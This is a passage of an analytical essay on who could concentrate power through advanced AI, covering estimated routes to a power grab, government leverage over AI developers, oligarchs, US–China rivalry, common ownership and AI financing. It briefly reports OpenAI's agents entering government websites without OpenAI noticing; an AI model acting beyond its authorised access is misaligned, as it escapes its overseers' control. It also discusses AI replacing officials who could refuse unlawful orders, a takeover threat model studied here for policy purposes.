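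The numbers combine the author's intuitive estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitive estimates. The author describes the resulting ranges as wide, and an invented example shows why they would be. Suppose that a route to power has three steps, and that a forecaster gives each a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened. The whole route then has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. With 40 per cent for each step, the result is 6.4 per cent, and with 60 per cent it is 21.6 per cent. Two people who differ modestly about every step can thus reach overall estimates that differ by more than a factor of three. The 23 per cent is best read as one informed person's judgment, and the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the exact figures.

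Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler can't be voted out or stopped by an independent court, so the main thing he lacks is the technology. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. The company needs the leader's command of the police and the armed forces, and the leader needs the company's AI, which could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order.

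Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. The main reason nonplus gives for the low figure is that a government would probably notice the threat from a company on its own territory and could stop it. Still, that is about a third of the 23 per cent total, which is a large share for people who command no soldiers.

The threshold of 25 people also groups together rule by a single dictator, a committee, or four rival company owners. If an American president and a Chinese leader each ruled without limits at home, fewer than 25 people would control the future, but there would be two rival centres of power.

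The argument about company leaders assumes that the government can both see the danger and act on it, but it could lose either ability. Outsiders may never see a company's strongest models. The government could also become less able to act if the police and the army came to rely on the leading company's AI, as Cotra fears. So the government's advantage is largest now, and a president who waits until a company is obviously dangerous may act too late.

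### What the American government could make companies do in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" under which AI developers would give the government access to their top models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

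This is the clearest evidence that the government can compel a leading developer. Congress wrote the export-control laws to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and the Commerce Department can impose new restrictions under them without first going to court. In Weber's terms, the department gave a command and Anthropic obeyed. The department didn't have to buy the models, persuade the company's directors or win a shareholder vote.

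The episode lasted only 19 days, however, and it is unclear from the dates alone whether Anthropic or the government gave way. Outsiders have little information. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not say how the framework operated. An order to withdraw a product also mainly affects what a company sells, so it would have much less effect on a developer that kept its best AI for its own research.

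Officials can also act only on what they know. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that OpenAI did not notice. If a developer can miss what its own systems are doing, a government department may struggle to supervise several developers at once.

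OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to. This is harder to interpret than the order to Anthropic. A company may agree to a request because it shares the government's worries, because it wants a favour later, or because it expects an order if it refuses. A request carries more weight when it comes from officials who can close a product down, but OpenAI's agreement doesn't prove that they could have forced it to comply.

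The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a better test because neither side gave in. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defence work, and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic's lawsuits produced conflicting rulings. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic requested a new hearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still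 stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The Pentagon could therefore punish Anthropic, but it could not make the company sell on the Pentagon's terms. Refusing to sell would not let Anthropic decide how the American military uses AI, because the military can buy from other developers. Competition between the companies strengthens the government in this case. If Anthropic had been far ahead of its competitors, shutting it out might have hurt the Pentagon more than the company.

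The majority in the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The government won the right to exclude one supplier, but the ruling is awkward support for the view that governments hold the power, because the government would depend on any other supplier in the same way. Any developer that trains and updates a model has some influence over what it does, so the same argument would apply to every company that sells AI to the armed forces.

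The California ruling also shows that the American government has several centres of power. A president can order a department to act against a company within a day, but a judge can cancel the order, and Congress can change the law behind it. The president alone holds the decisive power only if the courts and Congress can't or won't stop him.

### How the Russian state subdued its oligarchs

Russia is the best-known modern case of a state turning on its richest businessmen. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, found that the oligarchs controlled a substantial part of the economy. Their companies were huge by Russian standards but not especially large in the world markets where most of them sold. The oligarchs also seemed to run their companies more efficiently than other Russian owners ran similar ones. Braguinsky, in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*,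 points out that this study covered only 22 of the largest groups, mostly at a single point in time.

In a later text, Guriev dates the height of the oligarchs' power to 2003, the year the state arrested the richest of them.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank won control of the oil company Yukos in 1995 for a little over $300 million. By 2003 Yukos was worth more than $20 billion. In 2000 Vladimir Putin had met leading businessmen at the Kremlin and reached an informal understanding that they could keep what they had if they stayed out of politics. But Khodorkovsky gave money to opposition parties, lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes and held talks about selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. In February 2003, in front of television cameras, he complained to Putin about official corruption.

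On 25 October 2003, armed officers boarded Khodorkovsky's private jet during a stop in Novosibirsk and arrested him. Prosecutors froze his holding in Yukos within a week, and the tax authorities' claims against the company eventually passed $27 billion. In December 2004 the state auctioned off Yukos's main production unit. An unknown firm won with a bid of $9.35 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm a few days later. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

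Khodorkovsky's excellent lawyers and influential friends abroad could not protect him from a state that controlled the prosecutors, the prisons and the tax inspectors. The other oligarchs gave him little help, and their rivalry made it easier for the state to subdue them one at a time. They had united against the Communists in 1996, but in 2003 each could hope that the state would leave him alone if he kept quiet.

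The businessmen who survived kept their fortunes only as long as Putin allowed it, much like the rich men in the type of oligarchy Jeffrey Winters calls sultanistic. Stanislav Markus, who studies Russian business, ranks them by how close they are to power. Putin's personal friends are the closest, followed by businessmen with backgrounds in the security services, and then outsiders with no such connections. This ranking would have made little sense in 1996, when President Yeltsin needed the businessmen's money to win an election.

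An American president would find it harder to repeat what Putin did. No Russian court stopped the campaign against Yukos, while a Californian court ruled against the Pentagon. The assets also differ. After Yukos's owner went to prison, Rosneft could pump oil from the same wells with much the same workforce. A government could seize an AI company's data centres and trained models, but the models would soon fall behind, and the people who know how to build the next one could resign, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. This protection will weaken if AI systems, which can't resign, take over the research.

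The Russian state also didn't rely on Yukos to run its ministries or plan its defence. It wanted the oil revenue, which any competent operator could supply. A government whose departments ran on a company's AI would have to worry about what would stop working if it arrested the company's head.

Khodorkovsky's defeat gave ordinary Russians no more control over their government. Guriev and Rachinsky mention the argument that only the oligarchs could then counter a predatory and corrupt bureaucracy, so they were the one group both willing and able to lobby for better market institutions. This is a generous view of men who had often corrupted officials themselves, but their defeat did remove a check on the Kremlin. Guriev himself recommended "political antitrust", meaning preventing rich businessmen from capturing the state. Putin did prevent this, but mostly by making the oligarchs depend on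 him.

### Bremmer's technopolar world

The best-known case against the view that states are in charge comes from Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he recalls that states have fought the wars, written the laws and controlled the flow of goods and information since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. His essay *The Technopolar Moment* (Foreign Affairs, October 2021) argues that a handful of technology companies now rival states for geopolitical influence. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), he describes the world as "Not unipolar, not bipolar, not multipolar, technopolar", because these companies are geopolitical actors in their own right.

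On this account, the companies hold a form of sovereignty over digital space. They decide who may speak, what people can buy and which programs will run, and they can change the rules faster than any parliament. In January 2021, after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Facebook and Twitter shut Donald Trump, then still president, out of his accounts. No court had ordered them to do so, and Trump had no effective way to overrule them.

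Bremmer's second essay, *The Technopolar Paradox*, opens with a more serious example, from the war in Ukraine. In his account, Russian forces were advancing on Kyiv in February 2022 and attacking Ukraine's communications. Within days Elon Musk's SpaceX sent thousands of terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, and charged nothing for the connection. Months later Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend the service to Crimea, which Russia occupied. Musk refused, saying he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He had made a decision about a military operation that a government would normally make.

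But other governments have made Musk back down. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked his social network X nationwide because it had ignored orders to remove accounts and had no legal representative there. The court also took money from Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to pay X's fines. X gave in after about five weeks. Brazil probably had more leverage than Ukraine because its people could manage without X for a month, and Ukraine's army needed Starlink every day. Military strength can't explain the difference, since Brazil isn't a superpower.

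A government's dependence on a company thus seems to matter more than the company's wealth. The United States had more leverage over SpaceX than Ukraine did, because it regulates the company and is one of its largest customers. In 2023 the Pentagon also signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. For most other governments, frontier AI could resemble Starlink more than X. They have no leading developer under their own laws, and their power over a foreign supplier would depend on whether they could replace it.

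Bremmer's 2021 essay sketched three possible futures and did not claim that the companies were bound to win. He looks back at the essay and lists the three in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question*. In the first, companies displace governments as the main sovereigns of a global digital order. In the second, a technological cold war breaks out and states regain control over a fragmented internet. In the third, states lose their dominance to a new order led by technology firms.

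In *The Technopolar Paradox*, published in May 2025, he shifted his emphasis to what the subtitle calls a "frightening fusion of tech power and state power". This matters because a contest between companies and states can have a winner only if they remain separate. If the owner of a technology company runs part of the government, as Musk did that spring, it is hard to say whether the company controls the government or the government controls the company.

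### An alliance between a leader and a company

The fusion that Bremmer describes resembles a much milder form of the second large route in the Forethought essay. The United States has shown several signs of this fusion. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel. Görgen argues that self-regulation became state policy on 29 September 2026, when Trump added his signature to a "morally binding" commitment by AI executives.

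An alliance of this kind gets around the obstacles that stop either partner acting alone. The company no longer has to fear regulation by its own government, and the president can carry out surveillance or spread propaganda without the cooperation of thousands of officials. He can also reward the company with contracts and use regulation against its competitors. The group of rivals could then shrink to one favoured company and several others that survive only if he tolerates them.

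The partners still have reasons to distrust each other. Musk, who had helped pay for Trump's 2024 campaign, fell out with him publicly in June 2025 over a tax bill. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start to decommission its Dragon spacecraft, the only American vehicle then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump didn't cancel the contracts.

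Each man could have done the other serious damage, and neither could easily replace what he would have lost, so this was much closer to bargaining between two powers than to a ruler disciplining a subject. An alliance over AI could last longer because more would be at stake, but it would have the same weakness. The president would need to know that the company hadn't kept hidden control over the AI he relied on, and the company's leaders would need to know that he wouldn't take the AI and remove them.

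A democratic leader faces limits that don't depend on the company. He can lose the next election, and judges and legislators can act against him before then. The danger grows if AI makes these checks easier to evade, which is why Cotra wants models that refuse to help anyone, including their makers, break the law. For the same reason, giving the government more power over AI companies is safer if a court or legislature shares that power than if the president holds it alone.

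### The United States and China

If states do hold the decisive power, two of them may matter most. Discussing who will decide how people govern AI, Parekh distinguishes "a few labs" from "one capital" and "two capitals". The two capitals would most likely be Washington and Beijing, since nearly all leading developers are subject to one government or the other, but these governments control their companies in different ways.

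China's government showed that it could push Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and the country's most famous businessman, out of public life without imprisoning him, and then let him back in. In October 2020 Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later they halted the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant, which would have raised about $37 billion. The authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. In February 2025 he reappeared at a televised meeting between Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs.

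The Chinese state also has quieter ways to influence companies. The Communist Party has committees inside many private companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A stake that small can matter a great deal in China when the state is behind it, whereas American founders get control by attaching extra votes to their shares.

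| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop the national leader from punishing a company | Courts and Congress, at least sometimes | Nobody outside the party leadership |
| Main means of influence over developers | Contracts, export controls and requests | Regulators, party committees and small shareholdings with board seats |
| What it can withhold from the other | Advanced chips and design software | Gallium and rare-earth metals |

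Nvidia's experience suggests that a focus on states still explains a lot about technological competition between America and China, although Bremmer complained in 2021 that most analysis of it was "stuck in a statist paradigm". In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and the company expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and the government relented. That August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip. Huang had enough influence to change the American government's mind, but Nvidia also needed the Chinese government's cooperation to sell the chip.

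Neither the United States nor China can give orders to the other. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. Car makers in several countries had to stop production lines, and the two governments negotiated a truce. The United States restricts China's supply of advanced chips, but Chinese developers have still released competitive models. This is multipolar concentration among states, with two main powers instead of four or five companies.

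The United States and China could also affect each other's internal politics. An American president who fears that China will overtake the United States has a reason to protect leading American AI companies from regulation, and the companies have a reason to encourage the fear. GZERO Media's *The next great game* reports Bremmer's view that there are competing models of sharing power between governments and companies, and that how well each does over a decade will decide whether democracy or autocracy has the upper hand. If the Chinese model seemed to produce better AI, American leaders might copy China's control over companies without adopting the rest of its system.

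Smaller states can still matter where they have authority over a company that everyone needs. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, but it has never delivered one to a customer in China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not given it a licence.

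## Shared owners and lenders: how independent the rival companies are

The number of rival companies is a good measure of how many centres of power there are only if each company makes its own decisions. Their ownership gives some reason to doubt that they do. The same three fund managers are among the largest shareholders of Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Alphabet, and three of those four companies have agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

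Shared owners could weaken competition, since an investor with shares in two rivals gains little when one takes a customer from the other. They could also use votes or contracts to steer several companies the same way. Finally, they could expose the companies to the same failures, because one investor in trouble would hurt them all. Only influence over decisions would turn several centres of power into one, because companies that compete weakly or are exposed to the same failures can still make their own decisions.

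### What the three largest index managers own

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are best known for index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500 (about 500 of the largest American listed companies) instead of choosing the ones they expect to do best. Savers supply the money and take the gains and losses, but the fund managers normally cast the votes that come with the shares.

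Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* puts the combined holding of the Big Three fund managers at roughly 20 per cent of the American stock market. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) puts it at more than 25 per cent of the shares of most S&P 500 companies, though that figure comes from 2019 research. Vanguard's S&P 500 fund alone held 636 million Nvidia shares at the end of July, worth about $128 billion (Vanguard, 2026).

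Each manager alone rarely holds more than a tenth of a company. But counted as a single shareholder, the three were the largest owner of 88 per cent of S&P 500 companies in 2015, according to a study cited in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020).

John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, calls the result the "problem of twelve". In *The Future of Corporate Governance Part I* (2018), he predicted that roughly twelve people would soon have "practical power over the majority of U.S. public companies". He meant the senior staff of the index managers, who decide how their firms vote. His later book adds private equity firms, which buy whole companies and now manage more than $12 trillion in the United States, according to Harvard Law School.

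Coates's best example is the oil company Exxon. In 2021 a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 per cent of Exxon, nominated its own candidates for the board because it thought the company was ignoring climate change. All three index managers backed some of them, and three won seats. Exxon then began to invest billions of dollars in storing carbon underground. Coates calls this "kind of a radical change", according to an account by Harvard Law School.

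### How often their votes decide anything

Exxon was an unusual case. Vanguard voted for 8.6 per cent of the candidates who challenged sitting directors at about 3,000 American companies, State Street for 11 per cent and BlackRock for 14 per cent, according to figures from the data provider Diligent cited by Semafor. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026) reports that shareholders overall gave company managers' own proposals average support of 95.6 per cent in 2025, and that the ten largest fund managers were more supportive than the next forty. Support for shareholders' proposals on environmental and social questions fell from 18.8 per cent in 2023 to 11.6 per cent in 2025.

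Index managers have little reason to do more. A fund that charges 0.03 per cent a year earns $300,000 on a $1 billion holding. If the fund's staff persuaded the company to make changes that raised its value by a tenth, savers would gain $100 million and the manager would collect an extra $30,000 a year. Competing index funds would gain just as much without doing any of the work. Hu and colleagues report that for each $1 billion BlackRock has invested in a company, it spends less than four working days and $5,000 a year overseeing that company, and the other two spend about half as much.

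Hu and colleagues also estimated how much the index funds' votes matter. They recalculated the results of more than 600,000 shareholder votes held between 2005 and 2025, splitting the index funds' votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. Only 12 results changed, and none was a director election. If the data cover the Exxon contest, the other shareholders would probably have elected the same directors without the index funds.

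The funds' participation still matters when their opinions don't affect the result. If index funds had not voted, about 2,000 results would have changed, and one meeting in ten would have had too few votes to be valid. Some proposals need a majority of all the shares a company has issued, so not voting has the same effect as voting against.

This is good evidence that the index funds rarely impose a result that other investors oppose, but weaker evidence about their influence behind the scenes. Fund managers meet executives in private, and executives may drop a plan because they expect to lose the vote, which would not appear in the data.

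The managers have started to let clients choose how their shares are voted, but few do so. By the end of 2024, Vanguard had invited more than a million people to take part, and about 40,000 had signed up. Most of them chose policies that favour company management. The INDEX Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest index managers copy other shareholders' votes. Judging by these figures, that would change who appears to be in charge but almost nothing else.

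Fund managers have the least influence where a founder controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. They have more influence at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, where no founder has a majority of the votes.

### The network of 147 companies

*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011), a study by researchers at ETH Zurich, makes a more dramatic claim about shared ownership. Its findings do not quite support newspaper reports that 147 companies control the world economy.

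They began with 43,060 multinational companies in a 2007 database and traced ownership up through shareholders and down through the companies in which the multinationals held shares, until they had about 600,000 companies and people joined by a million ownership links. In their simplest model of who controlled whom, anyone with more than half of a company's shares controls all of it. Suppose that a bank owns 51 per cent of a company with $10 billion in revenue, and that company owns 51 per cent of another with $5 billion. The bank is counted as controlling the full $15 billion, although it is entitled to only 26 per cent of the second company's profits (0.51 × 0.51). Other versions of the model gave minority shareholders some control and produced similar results.

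By this measure, 737 shareholders held 80 per cent of the control over the multinationals' combined revenue. A core of 147 companies, which largely owned one another, held nearly 40 per cent. About three-quarters of the core were financial firms.

The main criticism of the study by Vitali and colleagues is that a financial firm often holds shares for somebody else and has no plans for the companies. The finance blog Naked Capitalism (2011) called the study "garbage-in, garbage out" because it ignored how fund managers hold and vote their shares. One of the blog's writers said the result looked like a list of people who *aren't* in control. Faust (2014) adds that institutional investors don't always want the same things and often lack the will or energy to influence managers. Vitali and colleagues acknowledged that no study had shown whether the core ever acted as a bloc. Their list of leading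 shareholders included Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt the year after their data end.

Mizuno and colleagues show how much depends on the definition of control. In their example, shareholder B owns 40 per cent of a company, C owns 30 per cent and D owns 30 per cent. Nobody has a majority, so under a majority rule nobody is in control. But any two of the three can form a majority, so Mizuno and colleagues give each a one-third chance of casting the vote that decides. Now suppose that C also owns half of D, and so has an even chance of controlling D's votes. C's chance of prevailing becomes

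½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔

B has the largest direct stake, but its chance falls to one sixth. When Mizuno and colleagues applied this method to 49 million companies in 2016, they found that financial firms were less powerful, and governments more powerful, than earlier work had suggested. Both methods measure what shareholders could do with their power, so neither shows what they actually did.

### How a shared investor changes the concentration index

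Shared owners might weaken competition even if they never tell the companies what to do. If the same people own two rival shops, a price war costs them money whichever shop wins. Economists call this common ownership. The ordinary Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) treats every firm as independent, so Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a modified version in 2000 that accounts for common ownership.

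The modified index assumes that a firm's managers care about their shareholders' total wealth, including what those shareholders earn from rival firms. Managers of firm A therefore give each dollar of firm B's profit a weight *w* compared with a dollar of their own. To find *w*, multiply each investor's share of the control over A by that investor's share of B's profits, and add up the results. Then divide by the same sum calculated with A's profits:

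*w* = Σ (control of A × share of B's profits) / Σ (control of A × share of A's profits)

If *w* is 0, A's managers ignore B's profits, as textbook competitors do. If *w* is 1, they care as much about B's profits as about A's, and have no reason to compete.

Take two firms with half the market each. The ordinary index is 50² + 50² = 5,000. One investor owns 20 per cent of both firms, a different person owns the other 80 per cent of each, and control goes with shares. Then

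*w* = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.04 / 0.68 ≈ 0.059

Suppose two firms each have half the market, and one investor owns 20 per cent of both. If a separate owner holds the other 80 per cent of each firm, managers would value a dollar of the rival's profit at about six cents. This weight, *w*, is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64). The modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adjusts market concentration for shared ownership, rises from 5,000 by 2 × 50 × 50 × *w*, or about 294. If thousands of tiny shareholders own the remaining 80 per cent instead, their squared holdings come to almost nothing, so *w* is practically 0.04/0.04 = 1. The index then rises by 5,000 to 10,000, the same as for a monopoly.

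| Who owns the rest of each firm | Weight on the rival's profit | Rise in the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One other person, with 80% | 0.06 | 294 |
| A founder with 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes, and many tiny holders | 0.18 | about 920 |
| 100 holders with 0.8% each | 0.86 | about 4,310 |
| Many tiny holders | 1 | 5,000 |

The investor holds 20 per cent in every row, so the jump comes entirely from splitting up the other shareholders. That is hard to accept as a description of how managers behave. The tiny holders together still own 80 per cent of their firm, and all of them would be richer if it beat its rival. They can also vote, sell their shares or accept a takeover bid, yet the formula gives them no weight. If everyone else's holdings were small enough, an investor with 1 per cent of each firm would have the same effect as one with 20 per cent.

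The founder's row uses Zuckerberg's proportions at Meta in 2025. The founder's votes reduce the shared investor's control over the firm, so the index rises by less than a fifth of what it would with no founder. Even this probably overstates the rise, since a holder with 61 per cent of the votes wins every ordinary vote. If a majority counts as full control, the shared investor has none and the index doesn't rise. Founder control therefore makes a company more independent of its rivals, though it also makes the company harder for its other owners to restrain.

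### The airline study and the replies

The best-known evidence that common ownership raises prices comes from American airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu calculated the modified index for each route in each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and checked whether fares rose where the airlines' owners came to overlap more. They estimated that common ownership made tickets 3 to 7 per cent more expensive on the average route.

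A simple correlation between shared ownership and fares could be misleading, so the study also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager. The purchase suddenly increased the overlap between airlines' owners, by more on some routes than on others. BlackRock almost certainly didn't make the purchase because of air fares, yet fares rose more on the routes where the overlap grew more.

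Critics found a weakness in the index, which depends on market shares as well as on who owns the airlines. If an airline cuts its flights on a route, for instance, fares and market shares can change together without any influence from investors. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) replied in the same journal that the link with fares comes from the market shares, not from ownership or control. They also questioned how the original study treated bankrupt airlines, whose shareholders have little control. O'Brien, who had helped create the modified index, was on another team that found no effect on fares. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu have defended their result.

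Studies of other industries don't settle whether common ownership weakens competition. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) found that breakfast cereal makers' prices fit the assumption that each company pursues its own profit better than the assumption that each takes account of its owners' other holdings. But Miguel Antón and colleagues (2023) found that executives' pay depends less on their own company's results where common ownership is higher. Common owners might therefore weaken competition without giving any instructions, because a chief executive who earns little extra by beating a rival may not try very hard.

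The evidence is too weak to show that common ownership generally raises prices by much. Harm from higher prices is plausible where a few shareholders own large stakes in every competitor and no founder can outvote them, but the modified index shouldn't be read as a measure of that harm.

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production and raise prices. The fund managers denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. American competition law is lenient towards people who buy shares purely as an investment, so the states argued that the managers had actively pressed the companies to produce less. A ruling against the managers would show that large shareholders mustn't coordinate competitors, but not that owning the shares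 is harmful in itself.

### Who owns and supplies OpenAI and Anthropic

The ties between AI companies are more direct, because the investors are often suppliers and sometimes competitors too. Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to court documents reported by Fortune (2026), and its stake is capped by contract. Amazon doesn't publish its percentage, but in June Fortune estimated that its stake was worth $135 billion to $160 billion, or 14 to 17 per cent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time.

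Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, although later investors will have reduced that share. In November 2025 Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion and Nvidia promised it up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $30 billion from Nvidia and up to $50 billion from Amazon.

| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | What it supplies |
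| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | About 27% (October 2025) | Up to $5 billion promised | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion promised | 14 to 17% (estimate) | Cloud computing and its own chips |
| Nvidia | $30 billion promised | Up to $10 billion promised | Chips |
| Google | None announced | About 14% | Cloud computing and its own chips |

So OpenAI and Anthropic, probably the two fiercest competitors in AI, share three of their most important backers.

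The AI companies also commit to spend very large sums with their investors. When Anthropic accepted Microsoft's money, it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Amazon invested a further $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial targets, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

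Amazon and Google also pay Anthropic for its models, which they resell to their own customers. In June, PitchBook (2026) gave the quality of Anthropic's revenue a very high score, but warned that it would lower the score if growth from existing customers looked much weaker without Amazon and Google.

### Whether these ties soften competition

Google has the clearest reason to compete less hard, since it owns 14 per cent of Anthropic and sells its own Gemini models against Anthropic's Claude. Suppose a customer worth $10 a year in profit to either company switches from Claude to Gemini. Google gains $10 but loses $1.40 through its stake in Anthropic, so its shareholders gain only $8.60. Anthropic also rents Google's chips. If Google had been making another $2 in profit from the chips used to serve that customer, the gain would fall to $6.60.

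These invented numbers illustrate how a supply contract can weaken the motive to compete more than the shares do, though most of the motive survives. A 14 per cent stake with no votes has a modest effect on the modified index. If Google and Anthropic each had half of the market, the stake would add 0.14 × 50 × 50 = 350 points, because only Google's managers would have a reason to compete less hard.

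The same money has also made the market more competitive. Without Amazon and Google, Anthropic might not have been able to afford the computing power to challenge OpenAI. Prices for models of a given quality fell steeply while most of these ties were forming, so any weakening of competition was too small to prevent the drop. Competition could weaken further if the backers stopped paying for growth and wanted profits from both companies.

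### What the investors can make the developers do

The investors have less control than their large investments might be expected to give them. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and the OpenAI Foundation can choose all of OpenAI's directors regardless of how many shares Microsoft owns. Britain's competition regulator concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

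Contracts probably matter more than shareholder votes. A developer can ignore an unhappy shareholder for a while, but its models stop working if it loses its computers. The OECD warns that preferential deals with the leading chip and cloud companies could give a handful of firms a decisive advantage. A supplier might also favour its own models or hurry a developer into releasing a product.

Investing in a customer gives a supplier a reason not to press it too hard. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would damage a stake worth well over $100 billion and lose one of its largest customers. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of them alone could shut it down immediately, though losing any of them would harm it. OpenAI also no longer relies only on Microsoft for computing.

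In Max Weber's terms, these companies bargain with one another, and none can expect the others to obey. Microsoft's job offers helped defeat OpenAI's board in November 2023, but Microsoft was backing what most of the staff already wanted. It would have found it much harder to impose a chief executive they opposed.

### Circular financing and the danger of failing together

Commentators call a deal circular when a supplier gives money to a customer who then spends it on the supplier's products. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres full of Nvidia's chips. The following February, they settled on $30 billion instead. Such a deal raises the supplier's sales, which may raise its share price and make it easier to finance the next deal. Outsiders then find it hard to tell how much demand would exist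 without the supplier's money.

Circular deals can be legitimate, since the supplier delivers real chips and gets shares that may become very valuable. Amazon's latest offer to Anthropic covers at most a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend with Amazon. The remaining $75 billion or more has to come from customers or other investors, and the danger is that they won't provide it. Around 2000, the telephone equipment maker Lucent lent money to young telecom companies to buy its equipment. When many of those companies failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

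The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this is tying the global financial system more closely together, making trouble in one part more likely to spread to another. It judges that the British financial system has been resilient so far.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, don't appear among a company's ordinary debts, so investors can't easily work out what it might have to pay.

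Many of these promises go through special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold one set of assets and the loans that paid for them. Augment describes one that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging with about $36 billion of debt. The vehicle would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, and the lenders would depend on Anthropic's rent to be repaid. If Anthropic couldn't pay, the lenders would own many used chips, probably at a time when few other companies wanted them.

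Microsoft has a similar exposure to OpenAI. In January 2026 it told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion that its customers had contracted to pay in future. A supplier that depends so heavily on one customer can't easily let it fail, which gives the customer some power over the supplier.

Shared backers also make it much more likely that several developers will fail at once. Suppose four developers each have a 10 per cent chance of running out of money in a given year. If their troubles are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If all four depend on the same investors, who have a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing, the chance is one in ten. The real companies lie between these extremes, because Google can fund its models from advertising revenue while OpenAI and Anthropic still need outside money.

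The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who never chose to invest in AI would share the losses from a crash. Nvidia alone made up 7.55 per cent of Vanguard's S&P 500 fund in July, so a pension saver with $100,000 in the fund had $7,550 in one chip maker. A crash would hurt some companies more than others. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have other profitable businesses and could buy a failing developer's staff and computers cheaply. The number of independent AI companies could then fall quickly, even if their shared investors had never told any of them what to do.

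## How far wealth decides public policy

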